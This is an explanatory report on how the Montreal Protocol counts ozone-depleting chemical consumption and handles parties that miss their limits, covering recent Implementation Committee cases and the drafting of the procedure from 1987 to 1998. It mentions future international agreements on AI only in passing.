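# How the ozone treaty handles countries that break its rules, and what that suggests for AI agreements

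## The ozone treaty and the problem of countries that miss their targets

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which governments phase out the industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Where it thins, more of that light reaches the ground, causing skin cancers and cataracts, weakening immune systems and damaging crops and marine life. The first chemicals on the treaty's list were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The treaty took effect in January 1989 and now has 198 parties, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. A party is a state, or the European Union, that has accepted the treaty's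 obligations.

The earlier Vienna Convention of 1985 had committed governments to monitoring, research and the exchange of data, but not to any cut in the chemicals. The Protocol required cuts, and the parties have since deepened them and extended them to more chemicals. An adjustment tightens the timetable for a chemical already on the list and takes effect automatically. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. An amendment of 1992 added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-depleters that industry had adopted in place of CFCs. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that 173 parties had ratified it by July 2026.

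### Two timetables

Developed and developing countries have different deadlines for the same cuts. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) office in Nairobi that services the treaty, lists the two timetables for CFCs side by side in its *Annex A* summary. The percentages are cuts from a baseline, the past level of production or consumption that the treaty uses to measure a party's progress.

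| Step for CFCs | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
| 50% cut | no such step | 1 January 2005 |
| 75% cut | 1 January 1994 | no such step |
| 85% cut | no such step | 1 January 2007 |
| 100% cut | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 2010 |

The right-hand column applies to what the treaty's officials call Article 5 parties. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person per year, either when the Protocol took effect for it or at any time up to 1 January 1999. It could then delay its cuts by ten years. For CFCs, the final date for these countries was fourteen years after the one for developed countries, because the ten years run from the schedule the parties adopted in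 London in 1990, and developed countries later moved their own final date earlier.

The baseline for developing countries is also odd, because the 1987 wording of *Article 5* based it on the years 1995 to 1997, which were still in the future. A developing country could therefore increase its use of CFCs first and make its cuts from the higher level. This was limited by a figure of 0.3 kilograms per head, which capped both consumption and the baseline.

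The zero limit on CFCs that applied to developed countries from 1996 had two exceptions, both in *Article 2A*. The first was for uses that the parties agree are essential. The second let producers in developed countries keep making CFCs for the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties, at first up to their average output for that purpose in 1995–97, then in falling steps until 2010. Until then, a factory in a developed country could lawfully make CFCs for export, even though almost nobody there could lawfully buy new ones.

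The later chemicals follow the same pattern. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text, the limit on HCFCs for developed countries fell to zero on 1 January 2020. Developing countries froze theirs in 2013, had to be 67.5% below their baseline by 2025, and must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mostly for servicing old equipment. For HFCs, one group of developing countries must get down to 20% of its baseline by 2045, and the other to 15% by 2047.

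The treaty has only two timetables for phasing out the chemicals that destroy ozone, and a party outside Article 5 must meet the developed-country dates, whatever its income. This rule applied to most of the economies in transition, the formerly communist states of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that were moving to market economies. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty as an industrial power with its own CFC factories. After it broke up at the end of 1991, Russia and its neighbours still had developed-country obligations during a decade in which their output and tax revenues collapsed. The parties had also tightened the CFC schedule in 1990 and 1992, so these states had to make earlier and deeper cuts than the Soviet Union had agreed to, with far less money. In 1995 Russia declared that it could not make them on time.

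### How the treaty counts

Disputes over compliance depend on one calculated number, a party's consumption, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* defines as production plus imports minus exports. The treaty does not measure how much of a chemical leaks into the air or how much people use. Production excludes whatever the party destroys by an approved method and whatever chemical plants use up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for making something else.

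Chemicals differ greatly in how much ozone they destroy, so the treaty weights each one by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage that a tonne of it does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. In the Secretariat's list of controlled substances, CFC-11 has a potential of 1.0 and halon-1301 a potential of 10.0 (both in Annex A), while HCFC-22, a common coolant in air conditioners, has a potential of 0.055 (Annex C). Multiplying the tonnes of a chemical by its potential gives ODP tonnes, so a tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten ODP tonnes, about 180 times as much as a tonne of HCFC-22.

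Take a country that in one year makes 100 tonnes of a chemical with an ODP of 0.5, imports 20 tonnes and exports 30:

Consumption = 100 + 20 − 30 = 90 tonnes

Calculated consumption = 90 × 0.5 = 45 ODP tonnes

Suppose this country's baseline is 60 ODP tonnes and a 50% cut is now in force. Its limit is 30 ODP tonnes, so it is 15 over.

Two rules in Article 3, which sets out the calculations, affect what a government can do about such an excess. First, parties add up the weighted figures for each group of chemicals, and the limit for CFCs applies to the group total, so a country may use more of one CFC if it uses correspondingly less of another. Second, since 1993 a party may not subtract exports to states outside the treaty when calculating its consumption. If 10 of the 30 exported tonnes in the example had gone to such a state, consumption would have been 100 tonnes, or 50 ODP tonnes, and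 the breach would have been a third larger.

Measuring consumption is practical because a government can calculate it from the records of a few chemical plants and its customs service, without counting refrigerators. But old equipment can leak for decades without adding to any country's consumption. The definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside manufactured goods, so a shipment of refrigerators already filled with coolant does not count as an import of the coolant. The total also leaves out the output of any factory that appears in nobody's records.

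### Reports, licences and trade

The parties supply the figures themselves. Under *Article 7*, each party first sends the UNEP Ozone Secretariat its data for the baseline year, or its best estimate where it has no records, and then reports every year for each chemical. The annual report gives the amounts produced, destroyed, used as feedstock, imported and exported, and lists trade with parties separately from trade with non-parties. In its instructions for the data forms, the Secretariat tells governments not to make the treaty's deductions themselves. It makes the deductions and compares the result with the party's limit.

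Parties must report within nine months of the end of each year. If a factory starts to exceed its country's limit in January, the excess may therefore not appear in the Secretariat's figures until September of the following year, about 21 months later. Even then it appears only if the government reports it honestly, because the Secretariat has no inspectors. The duty to report is as binding as the duty to cut, so a party that sends no report is in breach whatever it consumes.

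Imports and exports were the hardest part of the calculation for governments to track, since a cylinder of CFC looks much like a cylinder of any other gas. In 1997 the parties amended the treaty to require licences. *Article 4B* obliges each party to run a system that bans importing or exporting controlled substances without a permit, whether they are new, used or recycled. The duty began in 2000 at the earliest, and developing countries could put off licensing some of the later chemicals for a few years. The parties' reasons, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's record of a later decision, were that licences let a government monitor the trade, catch smuggling and collect the data it has to report. The Secretariat keeps a list of the parties that have set up a system and passes it to the Implementation Committee, the body of ten parties that examines possible breaches.

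The treaty's strictest trade rules apply to states outside it. Under *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993, and the parties added similar bans as they added chemicals. They also must not give new subsidies or credits for exports that would help a non-party make the chemicals. A country that stayed out lost its lawful supply from nearly every producer if it had no factory of its own, and a country with a factory lost its customers among the parties.

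The negotiators allowed trade with a non-party to continue if it submits its data and the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly gathering of all parties, finds that it meets the limits. Duncan Brack, in a chapter on trade under the treaty, records that the negotiators disagreed in retrospect about whether it had mattered more to draw as many countries as possible into the treaty or to keep production from moving to countries outside it. The exemption fits the second aim better, since a state could keep its trade without joining, provided that it made the cuts.

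Almost every country has joined the treaty, so these bans have few targets, but they can still apply. A state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A government that ratified the original treaty but not a later amendment could therefore lose its trade in the chemicals the amendment covers.

None of this, by its wording, applies to a party that has accepted the controls and then exceeds them, but one small rule, Article 4A, does. If a party has taken all practicable steps but still cannot stop making a chemical for its own market after the final deadline, it must ban exports of used and recycled stocks of that chemical, except for destruction. The ban makes it harder to sell newly made CFCs abroad as recycled ones. Article 4A leaves other consequences to the non-compliance procedure, which sets out in writing how the parties raise, examine and answer a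 possible breach.

### Who pays

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries more time to comply but little else. Its parties undertook to "facilitate" access to substitute chemicals and to subsidies and credits for adopting them, but they set up no fund and specified no sums. In 1990, at their London meeting, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. *Article 10* now commits the Fund to meeting the agreed incremental costs of Article 5 parties, meaning the extra cost of doing without the controlled chemicals. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its machinery to use a different coolant, the Fund can pay for the new machinery. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of eligible costs, the Fund must take into account what the factory saves by the change. An Executive Committee, with balanced membership from developed and developing countries, oversees the spending, and agencies such as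 the World Bank and the UN Development Programme help carry out the Fund's work.

Contributions to the fund have grown as the treaty has covered more chemicals. The parties set contributions for 1993, the permanent fund's first year, at 113.34 million dollars, according to *Decision IV/18*, a summary in the environmental law database ECOLEX. In 2023 they agreed on just under 1 billion dollars for three years. The treaty's technical panel estimates that 2027–2029 will require between 1.28 and 1.76 billion dollars, and the parties are due to settle the amount in November 2026. At the July 2026 talks, the United States and Australia argued that the last round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, while China and Indonesia wanted the new amount to match the panel's assessment.

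The treaty itself also states, in Article 5, that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on developed countries providing finance and technology. If a developing country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot meet a limit because that help fell short, it may notify the Secretariat. Nobody may then invoke the non-compliance procedure against it until the Meeting of the Parties has considered the notice.

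Economies in transition outside Article 5 had no such protection. They could not draw on the Multilateral Fund and, as non-Article 5 parties, were supposed to pay into it, though Article 10 allows some contributions in kind or in national currency. Their funding came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund set up in 1991 that pays for projects with worldwide environmental benefits. Article 10 does not mention the Facility, and the parties to the Protocol do not govern it. The Facility's own council decides what to finance and on what terms. Advice was easier to get. According to UNEP's *Vital Ozone Graphics 3* (2018), its OzonAction branch helps both developing countries and economies in transition comply.

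### Help or penalties

The country in the earlier example consumes 45 ODP tonnes against a limit of 30. That figure would be the same whether its government could not afford to convert its factories or preferred to let a profitable industry carry on. Money and advice would help in the first case but would reward the government in the second. Cutting off trade might move the second government, but it could leave the first poorer, no closer to its target, and perhaps readier to quit the treaty or stop reporting. The other parties have to respond without fully knowing which government they face, and other countries tempted to miss a deadline can watch what they do.

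When countries miss their targets under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties have mostly responded with help. In November 2025, they suspended a party's treaty rights for the first time, closing off trade in HCFCs with North Korea. Scholars disagree about whether the treaty's record owes more to the help or to the prospect of such a penalty. Governments that negotiate limits on artificial intelligence will need to decide whether to help or penalise states that break their agreements.

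## How a case moves through the procedure

The parties adopted the non-compliance procedure under Article 8 of the Protocol in 1992 and last amended it in 1998. A case usually begins with a letter asking a government to explain why it missed its limit, since consumption figures don't show the reason. The Secretariat collects the facts, and the Implementation Committee examines them and recommends a response. Only the Meeting of the Parties can declare a party in non-compliance and decide what follows.

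### Opening a case

A case can start when one party doubts that another is meeting its obligations and, under paragraph 1, sends the Secretariat a written complaint with evidence. Under paragraph 2, the Secretariat sends the complaint to the accused party within two weeks, and that party has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it. The Secretariat must pass the papers to the Committee within six months of receiving the complaint, even if no reply has come.

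The Secretariat can also open a case itself. Under paragraph 3 it may ask a party to explain a figure in its annual data that looks too high. The party again has three months to reply, or longer if necessary. If it does not reply, or if administrative steps and diplomatic contacts do not settle the matter, the Secretariat reports it to the Meeting of the Parties and informs the Committee.

Finally, a party can report itself under paragraph 4 if it concludes that it cannot comply fully "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts". It explains the circumstances in writing to the Secretariat, which forwards the explanation to the Committee without a three-month wait.

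UNEP does not appear to publish a count of how often each route has opened a case, but two recent meetings of the Implementation Committee give an idea of the proportions. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) covers the meeting of 31 October and 1 November 2025, and its report of the same title (2026) covers the next one, on 18 and 19 July 2026. At these meetings the Committee took up six new cases of consumption above a limit. The Secretariat had raised five (Cabo Verde, Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia), and Israel had reported itself. No party had complained about another. Since the Secretariat sees every party's data, a government that suspects a neighbour can usually leave the question to the Secretariat instead of making an accusation.

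The Committee gives countries the full three months to reply. The Secretariat wrote to Tajikistan on 25 July 2025 about excessive HFC consumption in 2023, and again on 8 October about 2024. When the Committee met on 31 October, only the deadline for replying to the July letter had passed, so the decision that followed covered only 2023.

The wait can also delay a case by a year. Parties have until 30 September to report the previous year's data, and the Committee's second meeting of the year comes about a month later. If a party reports an excess on the last day and does not explain it, the three-month wait ends after that meeting. The Committee then cannot take up the case until the following July, and the Meeting of the Parties cannot decide it until November. If the breach began in January 2024, the Meeting could not decide the case until November 2026, 34 months later. One Committee member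 pointed out in 2025 that the reporting deadlines always fall just before the meetings, but he had no solution.

### What the Committee does

The Committee has ten member parties, two from each UN region, which serve two-year terms. It normally meets twice a year. Most attendees are environment ministry officials, who often run their own country's phase-out.

Paragraph 7 lists the Committee's functions. It receives complaints, self-submissions and the Secretariat's reports, and can ask for more information through the Secretariat. It tries to identify the facts and possible causes of a breach "as best it can", then makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties. It also exchanges information with the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund, so that recommendations about developing countries take account of the money they receive. Staff from the Fund and the agencies that carry out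 its projects attend the meetings and answer questions about the countries they work with.

The Committee cannot compel anyone to cooperate. It may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and in July 2026 a Secretariat official told members that, as far as he knew, the Committee had never done so. It also cannot require a government to attend its meetings. San Marino should have reported by July 2021 that it had a licensing system for HFCs, and in 2025 the parties invited it to send someone to the Committee's next meeting. San Marino neither replied nor came, and the Committee could only urge it to attend the following one.

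Under paragraph 8, the Committee aims for "an amicable solution" based on respect for the Protocol, so it looks for a settlement that the party accepts. It has no authority to waive a limit, however, and it can reject an offer. In 2025 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines proposed to bring its HFC consumption back within its limit by about 2035. Many members thought this too slow, and the parties asked for a new plan. In June 2026 the government submitted one that moved the date to 2027.

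The Committee may have to consider a case about a member's own country. Under paragraph 10, a party that is not on the Committee may take part when the Committee considers a complaint made by or about that party. Paragraph 11 bars every party involved in a matter, member or not, from taking part in drafting or adopting the recommendation on it. In practice members go further. In July 2026, the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the Committee discussed HFC data that their governments, among others, had failed to submit. Paragraph 11 covers only the Committee's work, so at the Meeting of the Parties the government concerned can speak and object like any other.

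Under paragraphs 15 and 16, Committee members must protect any information they receive in confidence, and the Committee leaves it out of its public report. Any party can ask the Secretariat for the information behind a recommendation, but must also keep the confidential parts secret. Even with these protections, countries do not always provide the documents. Somalia, for example, asked to raise its HFC consumption figure for 2022, one of its baseline years, by 172%. It told the Secretariat that security clearance and commercial secrecy were holding up the supporting papers, because the national intelligence agency monitors imports of some chemicals and gases. The Secretariat explained how the Committee treats confidential data, but Somalia still doubted that it could obtain everything. The Committee left the request open and asked again for the papers.

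### What the parties can decide

Under paragraph 9, the Committee reports to the Meeting of the Parties, which may then "decide upon and call for steps to bring about full compliance". The parties should have the report six weeks before they meet. In 2025 the Committee finished on a Saturday and the parties convened on the Monday. The indicative list, a separate one-page text, sets out three kinds of response:

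- Item A: assistance, including help with collecting and reporting data, technical help, technology, money, information and training.
- Item B: cautions.
- Item C: suspension of specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, with or without a time limit. These may concern production, consumption, trade, access to technology, the Fund, or the treaty's institutions. They may also concern "industrial rationalization", which allows one party to transfer part of its production allowance to another.

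The list is indicative, so the parties can choose other responses. Any suspension must follow the general rules of international law on suspending treaties. The suspension of North Korea's HCFC trade in November 2025 was an item C measure.

The parties usually combine items A and B. Their 2025 decisions on Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia all use the same two standard paragraphs. In the first, the parties undertake to treat the country like "a party in good standing" and continue its assistance, to the extent that it is working towards its targets. In the second, they caution that if it does not return to compliance they will consider item C, such as ensuring that exporters stop supplying the chemical. This measure comes from Article 4, whose trade bans otherwise apply to states outside the treaty. Mali, which had said it would ask to correct its baseline, received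 the offer of assistance without the caution. A country can therefore receive both assistance and a caution in the first decision on its case, before the parties know whether assistance alone would be enough.

The substantive discussion takes place in the Committee. Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues (2025) reported in *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* that the parties adopted all nine of the Committee's drafts that year, and approved the one on North Korea "without a material discussion". Legal advisers had asked the Committee to stop leaving square brackets around figures in its drafts, because brackets suggested that the parties might reopen the text.

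The procedure does not affect the Vienna Convention's own article on settling disputes between states. Parties that use that article must report the outcome to the Meeting of the Parties (paragraph 12), and the Meeting may issue an interim call or recommendations while the case is pending (paragraph 13). The Meeting may also ask the Committee for advice on a possible breach (paragraph 14).

### Zambia: a breach that was a counting error

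The treaty counts HFCs in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which weights them by how strongly they warm the climate. Zambia's limit for 2024 was 699,513 tonnes. On 30 May 2025 it reported consuming 1,166,837 tonnes, 67% over the limit. On 25 July the Secretariat asked for an explanation. Zambia answered on 8 October that the figure contained a typing error and that it would formally request a correction. It had not done so when the three-month deadline passed on 25 October. On 31 October, as the Committee's meeting began, Zambia sent new data that still put it over the limit.

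The Committee forwarded a draft decision, which the parties adopted on 7 November 2025. The decision put Zambia's consumption at 857,857 tonnes, 23% over the limit. The parties declared Zambia in non-compliance and asked it to explain the excess by 31 March 2026 and, if appropriate, to submit a plan of action. They added the standard offer of assistance and the standard caution.

Zambia replied on 24 March 2026 with a different explanation. Its data had counted refrigerant mixtures and then counted the chemicals in them again. For example, the common coolant R-410A is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, so an official who enters ten tonnes of R-410A and then five tonnes of each ingredient records twenty tonnes of imports instead of ten. Zambia removed the duplicates, reclassified some substances and checked the result against its revenue authority's import records and data from its statistics agency.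 The new total for 2024 was within the limit, so the corrections must have removed at least 158,344 tonnes.

The Committee's two reports give different figures for the consumption that started the case. The 2025 report gives 1,166,837 tonnes for 2024, while the 2026 report gives 857,857 tonnes for 2023. The 2025 draft decision mostly explains the difference, because it gives 857,857 tonnes as Zambia's consumption for 2024. Zambia first reported the larger number in May, and the smaller one is almost certainly the revision it sent on 31 October. The year in the 2026 report looks like a mistake, since the HFC limits for Zambia's group of developing countries began only in 2024.

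In July 2026 the Committee accepted the correction. It noted that Zambia's 2025 consumption, for which the data also had to be corrected, was within its limit too, and agreed that no further action was necessary. The Committee did not ask the parties to withdraw their November 2025 finding, so it stands even though the breach turned out to be an accounting mistake.

The evidence for the mistake comes from Zambia's own government. Customs records are harder to change afterwards than a reporting form, but UNEP's 2026 report mentions no outside check of them. Still, errors like this are common. By July 2026, six of the parties that the Secretariat had identified as possible cases based on their 2024 data had corrected their figures, and two more had obtained higher baselines. The Committee had no open questions about 2024 for any of the eight. If the parties had imposed penalties as soon as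 the figures showed an excess, they would have penalised all eight.

### Israel: a breach that the government chose

Israel used more HCFCs in 2024 than the treaty allowed, and its government did not dispute this. As a developed country under the treaty, Israel had to stop using new HCFCs in 2020, apart from a small allowance until 2030, mainly for servicing old equipment. The allowance for 2024 was 1.60 ODP tonnes, and Israel used 4.33, about 2.7 times as much.

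In November 2023, a month after the war in Gaza began, Israel's government issued a temporary emergency order that lifted its limits on HCFC imports for critical security, defence and life-saving medical uses. Military and hospital cooling systems still ran on these chemicals. Israel reported its excess consumption for 2024 on 30 September 2025, the deadline for that year's data. In the same communication, it acknowledged the breach, attributed it to extraordinary national circumstances, and predicted that consumption would be back within the limit in 2025.

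A month later the Committee noted this as a self-submission under paragraph 4, asked for a plan of action by 31 March 2026 and invited Israel to its next meeting. It sent the Meeting of the Parties no decision on Israel that year because the government had not had time to finish a plan. The parties therefore declared Zambia, whose figure was wrong, in non-compliance in November 2025, while Israel, which had admitted a much larger excess relative to its limit, had another year. The outcomes differed because of timing and because Zambia had let its three months pass without a formal explanation, whereas Israel had supplied one with its data.

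Israel submitted its plan on 30 March 2026. The plan committed the country to consuming no more than 1.645 ODP tonnes in 2025, apparently the same allowance before rounding, although 2025 was already over. The emergency order had expired on 28 October 2025, and Israel's actual consumption for that year was 0.47 ODP tonnes. Under the plan, the defence sector is to retire its HCFC cooling equipment by the end of 2027, and hospitals are to replace theirs in order of importance. Any old military systems that must stay in use are to run on recovered or recycled gas. This last promise is the least certain, because Israel's representative told a Committee member who asked about it that recovery and recycling were only beginning and that a facility built several years earlier had to come back into operation.

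She gave these answers at the July 2026 meeting, which Israel attended only for its own presentation. The members from Lebanon and Saudi Arabia stayed away during the presentation and took no part in the discussion that followed. The Committee then drafted a decision for the parties' next meeting, due in Kigali from 2 to 6 November 2026. The draft records the breach and the plan, and contains the usual caution and offer of assistance. Israel would receive the caution after a full year back within its limit, and it would serve as a warning against another breach.

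Paragraph 4 is for governments that cannot comply despite their best efforts. Israel had relaxed its own import limits to put military and medical needs first. The reports record no debate about whether that qualifies. The Committee accepted the explanation, and Israel's 2025 consumption figure confirmed its claim that the excess was temporary.

### Who sits on the Committee

The Meeting of the Parties elects the Committee, customarily by consensus. Each regional group agrees on its candidates, and the parties approve the list. In November 2025 this custom broke down over one seat.

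Five of the ten seats, one from each region, fell vacant at the end of that year. Kenya, Lebanon, Ecuador and Norway had their groups' backing, but the Eastern European group, which was already in dispute over its own membership, put nobody forward. Kyrgyzstan told the meeting that some countries in the group were trying to exclude five Central Asian states (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) after more than thirty years, and to stop them from submitting nominations. Russia and China supported the Central Asian states. The EU and several of its members replied that the Montreal Protocol was the wrong place to discuss regional groups.

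On the last evening Czechia, whose term was ending, nominated itself. Russia objected that the parties could elect only candidates whom a regional group had formally nominated. Czechia's supporters had a precedent from a few minutes earlier, when Kazakhstan had nominated itself for the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee and nobody had objected. Twenty-four countries spoke in favour of keeping Czechia on the list, but Russia, with Kyrgyzstan's support, would not accept it. China suggested electing the four agreed candidates and leaving the disputed seat for later. Czechia and the EU preferred to keep all the names in a single text. Shortly after midnight the parties agreed to call an extraordinary meeting for July 2026, without electing anyone.

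In a 2025 note to environment ministers, *37th meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, the presidency of the Council of the European Union and the European Commission attributed the failure to a "blockage by the Russian Federation". The account by Sollberger and colleagues supports much of this, since Russia opposed several attempts at compromise. It also includes the Central Asian states' complaint and the Chinese proposal that would have filled four of the five seats, both of which the EU's note leaves out.

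From January 2026 the Committee had five members: Benin, the Dominican Republic, Montenegro, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia. The Eastern European group still had two candidates when the parties met in Bangkok in July. According to UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, warned that the parties might have to vote. It would have been the first time in the Protocol's forty years that they failed to reach consensus.

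According to UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026), Armenia announced the next day that the group had agreed on Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy. The parties elected all five new members by acclamation, and the meeting lasted fifty minutes. The Committee chose Kenya's representative, Linda Kosgei, as its president and met four days later. Azerbaijan was one of the two members that left the room when the Committee reached the item on missing HFC data.

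The dispute caused little delay, because the Committee would not normally have met before July. But as long as the parties insist on consensus, one government can keep seats empty on the Committee, which examines every breach, possibly including that government's own. The disagreement over who belongs to the Eastern European group was still on the agenda in Bangkok that week.

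## Drafting the procedure, 1987 to 1998

The negotiators of 1987 left open what would happen to a country that broke the treaty. Article 8 of the Protocol required the parties to approve, at their first meeting, procedures for determining non-compliance and for treating parties in breach. That meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, ended without an agreed text. The parties adopted a provisional procedure in London in 1990 and a permanent one in Copenhagen in 1992, which they revised in 1998. During the drafting, governments proposed and then dropped automatic penalties, a list matching breaches to consequences, and a Committee with power to rule on breaches.

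### The American proposal

The United States brought a draft article on non-compliance to the Montreal conference in September 1987 and circulated it again a year later. UNEP's *Review of Technology* (1988) includes the text in an annex. Under the draft, any party could complain that another had broken the articles on cuts, on trade with non-parties or on reporting. A Compliance Committee, provisionally made up of a third of the parties, would weigh the evidence and report its conclusion along with any mitigating factors. The parties would then meet to accept or reject that conclusion.

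Under the draft, if they found a breach, the country would automatically count as a non-party for voting and trade for at least as long as the breach had lasted. A country that exceeded its CFC limit for three years would therefore have lost its vote, and its CFC trade with the other parties, for at least three years.

By the Helsinki meeting, the United States had withdrawn most of this. Its revised proposal, annexed to UNEP's *Note on procedures and institutional mechanism for determining non-compliance* (1989), included no committee and no automatic penalty. If the accused country disputed the complaint, the case would go to dispute settlement under Article 11 of the 1985 Vienna Convention. Article 11 starts with negotiation and mediation, followed by arbitration or the International Court of Justice if the states concerned accept them. Otherwise, the dispute goes to a conciliation commission,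 whose award is only a recommendation.

Once that process had ended, the parties could recommend that the country return to its limit, or go below it by a multiple of the excess. With a limit of 100 tonnes and consumption of 110, a multiple of two would have meant cutting consumption to 80 tonnes. They could also recommend assistance. If the country ignored them, they could make further recommendations.

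Other governments also preferred to stay close to Article 11. Finland drafted detailed rules for the conciliation commission, which would have had five months to reach an award, or up to ten with an extension. Senegal and Spain wanted a procedure linked to Article 11, with training and technology for developing countries.

In comments that UNEP (1989) circulated, Japan warned that suspending a party's vote or its treaty relations might drive the country out of the treaty. It preferred measures that called on a party to stop the violation. It also thought that binding restrictions on a party's rights might require an amendment to the Protocol, which would have bound only the parties that ratified it.

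### The interim procedure of 1990

The Helsinki meeting gave the problem to a group of legal experts, who had until 1 November 1989 to submit proposals, according to UNEP's *Decision I/8*. Patrick Széll, a British government lawyer who had chaired the talks in Helsinki, also chaired this group. He told the experts that they were dealing with a single narrow issue within one treaty, but that their answer was likely to set a precedent for international environmental law.

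UNEP's *Report of the First Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1989), on a four-day meeting in Geneva that July, records more agreement than the earlier drafts suggest. The group agreed that the procedure should not be confrontational and that there should be an Implementation Committee, a milder name than the Americans had proposed, with no judicial or "quasi-judicial" function. Only the Meeting of the Parties should take decisions on non-compliance, and these should be recommendations. Several delegates said they would not accept any supranational body reviewing their data. The group left out Finland's conciliation rules, partly for lack of time.

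The experts disagreed over whether to outline the possible responses to a breach or leave them to the parties' discretion. Most wanted the parties to adopt the procedure by an ordinary decision, because it would take effect at once and apply to everyone. Some worried about how this would affect an outvoted minority and whether the procedure might gradually become mandatory.

The parties adopted the experts' draft almost word for word in London in June 1990, as decision II/5, but only on an interim basis. The adopted text had eleven short paragraphs. A party with "reservations" about another could write to the Secretariat with supporting information, and the accused party would have "a reasonable opportunity to reply". The five-member Committee could consider complaints and whatever the Secretariat forwarded while preparing its regular reports on the parties' data, but it made recommendations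 only if the Meeting of the Parties asked for them. The Meeting could then call for steps towards full compliance, though assistance was the only kind of step the text named.

### The European list of breaches and consequences

The Committee held its first meeting in December 1990, and the experts returned to Geneva in April 1991 to turn the interim text into a permanent one. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, proposed keeping the 1990 wording and adding deadlines, a stronger role for the Secretariat, and a list of what should follow from each kind of breach. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1991) reproduces the proposal. Its main entries were these:

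| Breach | Possible consequences in the EEC's list |
|---|---|
| Failing to report data | Help with collecting data; provisional figures from the Secretariat; after repeated neglect, treatment as a non-party in trade |
| Misusing an allowance for extra production | Loss of the allowance for a set number of years |
| Exceeding a limit | Larger cuts in later years, or treatment as a non-party in trade |
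| Exceeding a limit despite money from the Multilateral Fund | Treatment as a non-party in trade, or loss of Fund money or of the ten-year delay |
| Trading with non-parties against the rules | Treatment as a non-party in trade |

The fourth entry applied only to developing countries that had not used their Article 5 right to notify the Secretariat that they could not comply. The EEC's list therefore revived the American sanction of 1987, but as one option among several, and placed assistance ahead of it for countries that failed to report.

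Many of the experts liked the idea of a list, but they were "firmly opposed" to describing its contents as sanctions or punitive measures and wanted it to be indicative. Three doubted that the group had the authority to write one. The experts asked the parties whether they wanted a list. In June 1991, in decision III/2, the parties requested an indicative list of measures and a catalogue of possible situations of non-compliance, bearing in mind the need to give countries all possible assistance.

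UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991), dated 8 November, came out of the experts' third meeting and no longer tied particular consequences to particular breaches. It has three items: assistance, cautions and suspension. The parties adopted them a year later with only trivial changes. Most of the EEC's penalties would still fit under suspension, which covers trade, production and the Fund, but the list does not specify when the parties should use it. The procedure adopted in 1992 does not list breaches either.

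This let the parties respond to the same excess with money for one country and a caution for another, depending on the cause. But no government could tell in advance what consequences it would face for a breach, and the parties had to agree on a penalty each time, with the country concerned present.

### Who may accuse whom

In 1990 the parties relied on governments to complain about each other. In 1991 a group of experts doubted that this would be enough, because the Secretariat received every party's data and would usually notice a problem first. But the experts also wanted the Secretariat to remain neutral, and thought it should not be able to start a case in the same way as a party.

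The EEC's draft would have let the Secretariat ask a government about "possible irregularities" and, without a satisfactory answer within three months, refer the matter straight to the Committee. The experts kept the question and the three-month limit but softened the referral. The Secretariat would instead include the matter in its report to the Meeting of the Parties and inform the Committee "accordingly". Brazil's expert still reserved his government's position on the whole paragraph. His objection failed, and most of the Committee's recent cases of excess consumption began with the Secretariat's questions.

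Some experts wanted the Committee to be able to start cases itself. Others saw a conflict of interest in a body that would raise a suspicion and then advise on it. The EEC also suggested that the Committee might request information from organisations and individuals. The final text included neither idea.

The group agreed unanimously that the Committee should have no judicial or executive powers. Many experts still wanted it to make recommendations without waiting for a request. Two did not, but the permanent procedure gave the Committee that right.

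### The text of 1992 and the review of 1998

The fourth Meeting of the Parties adopted the permanent procedure in Copenhagen in November 1992, as decision IV/5. It had sixteen paragraphs instead of eleven. Several additions were procedural, such as the rule that parties involved in a case take no part in drafting its recommendation, and the requirement that the Committee's report be public. The most important addition was paragraph 4, which lets a party report itself. Neither the interim text nor the EEC's proposal had a similar provision.

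Paragraph 4 mattered because it let a government admit a problem and ask for help without anyone accusing it. Russia's case, the procedure's first serious test, grew out of such an admission in 1995. By April 1998 the Committee had dealt with eleven economies in transition, according to UNEP's *Review of the Non-Compliance Procedure of the Montreal Protocol* (1998). The Secretariat told the experts who met that July that these cases had mainly concerned missing data.

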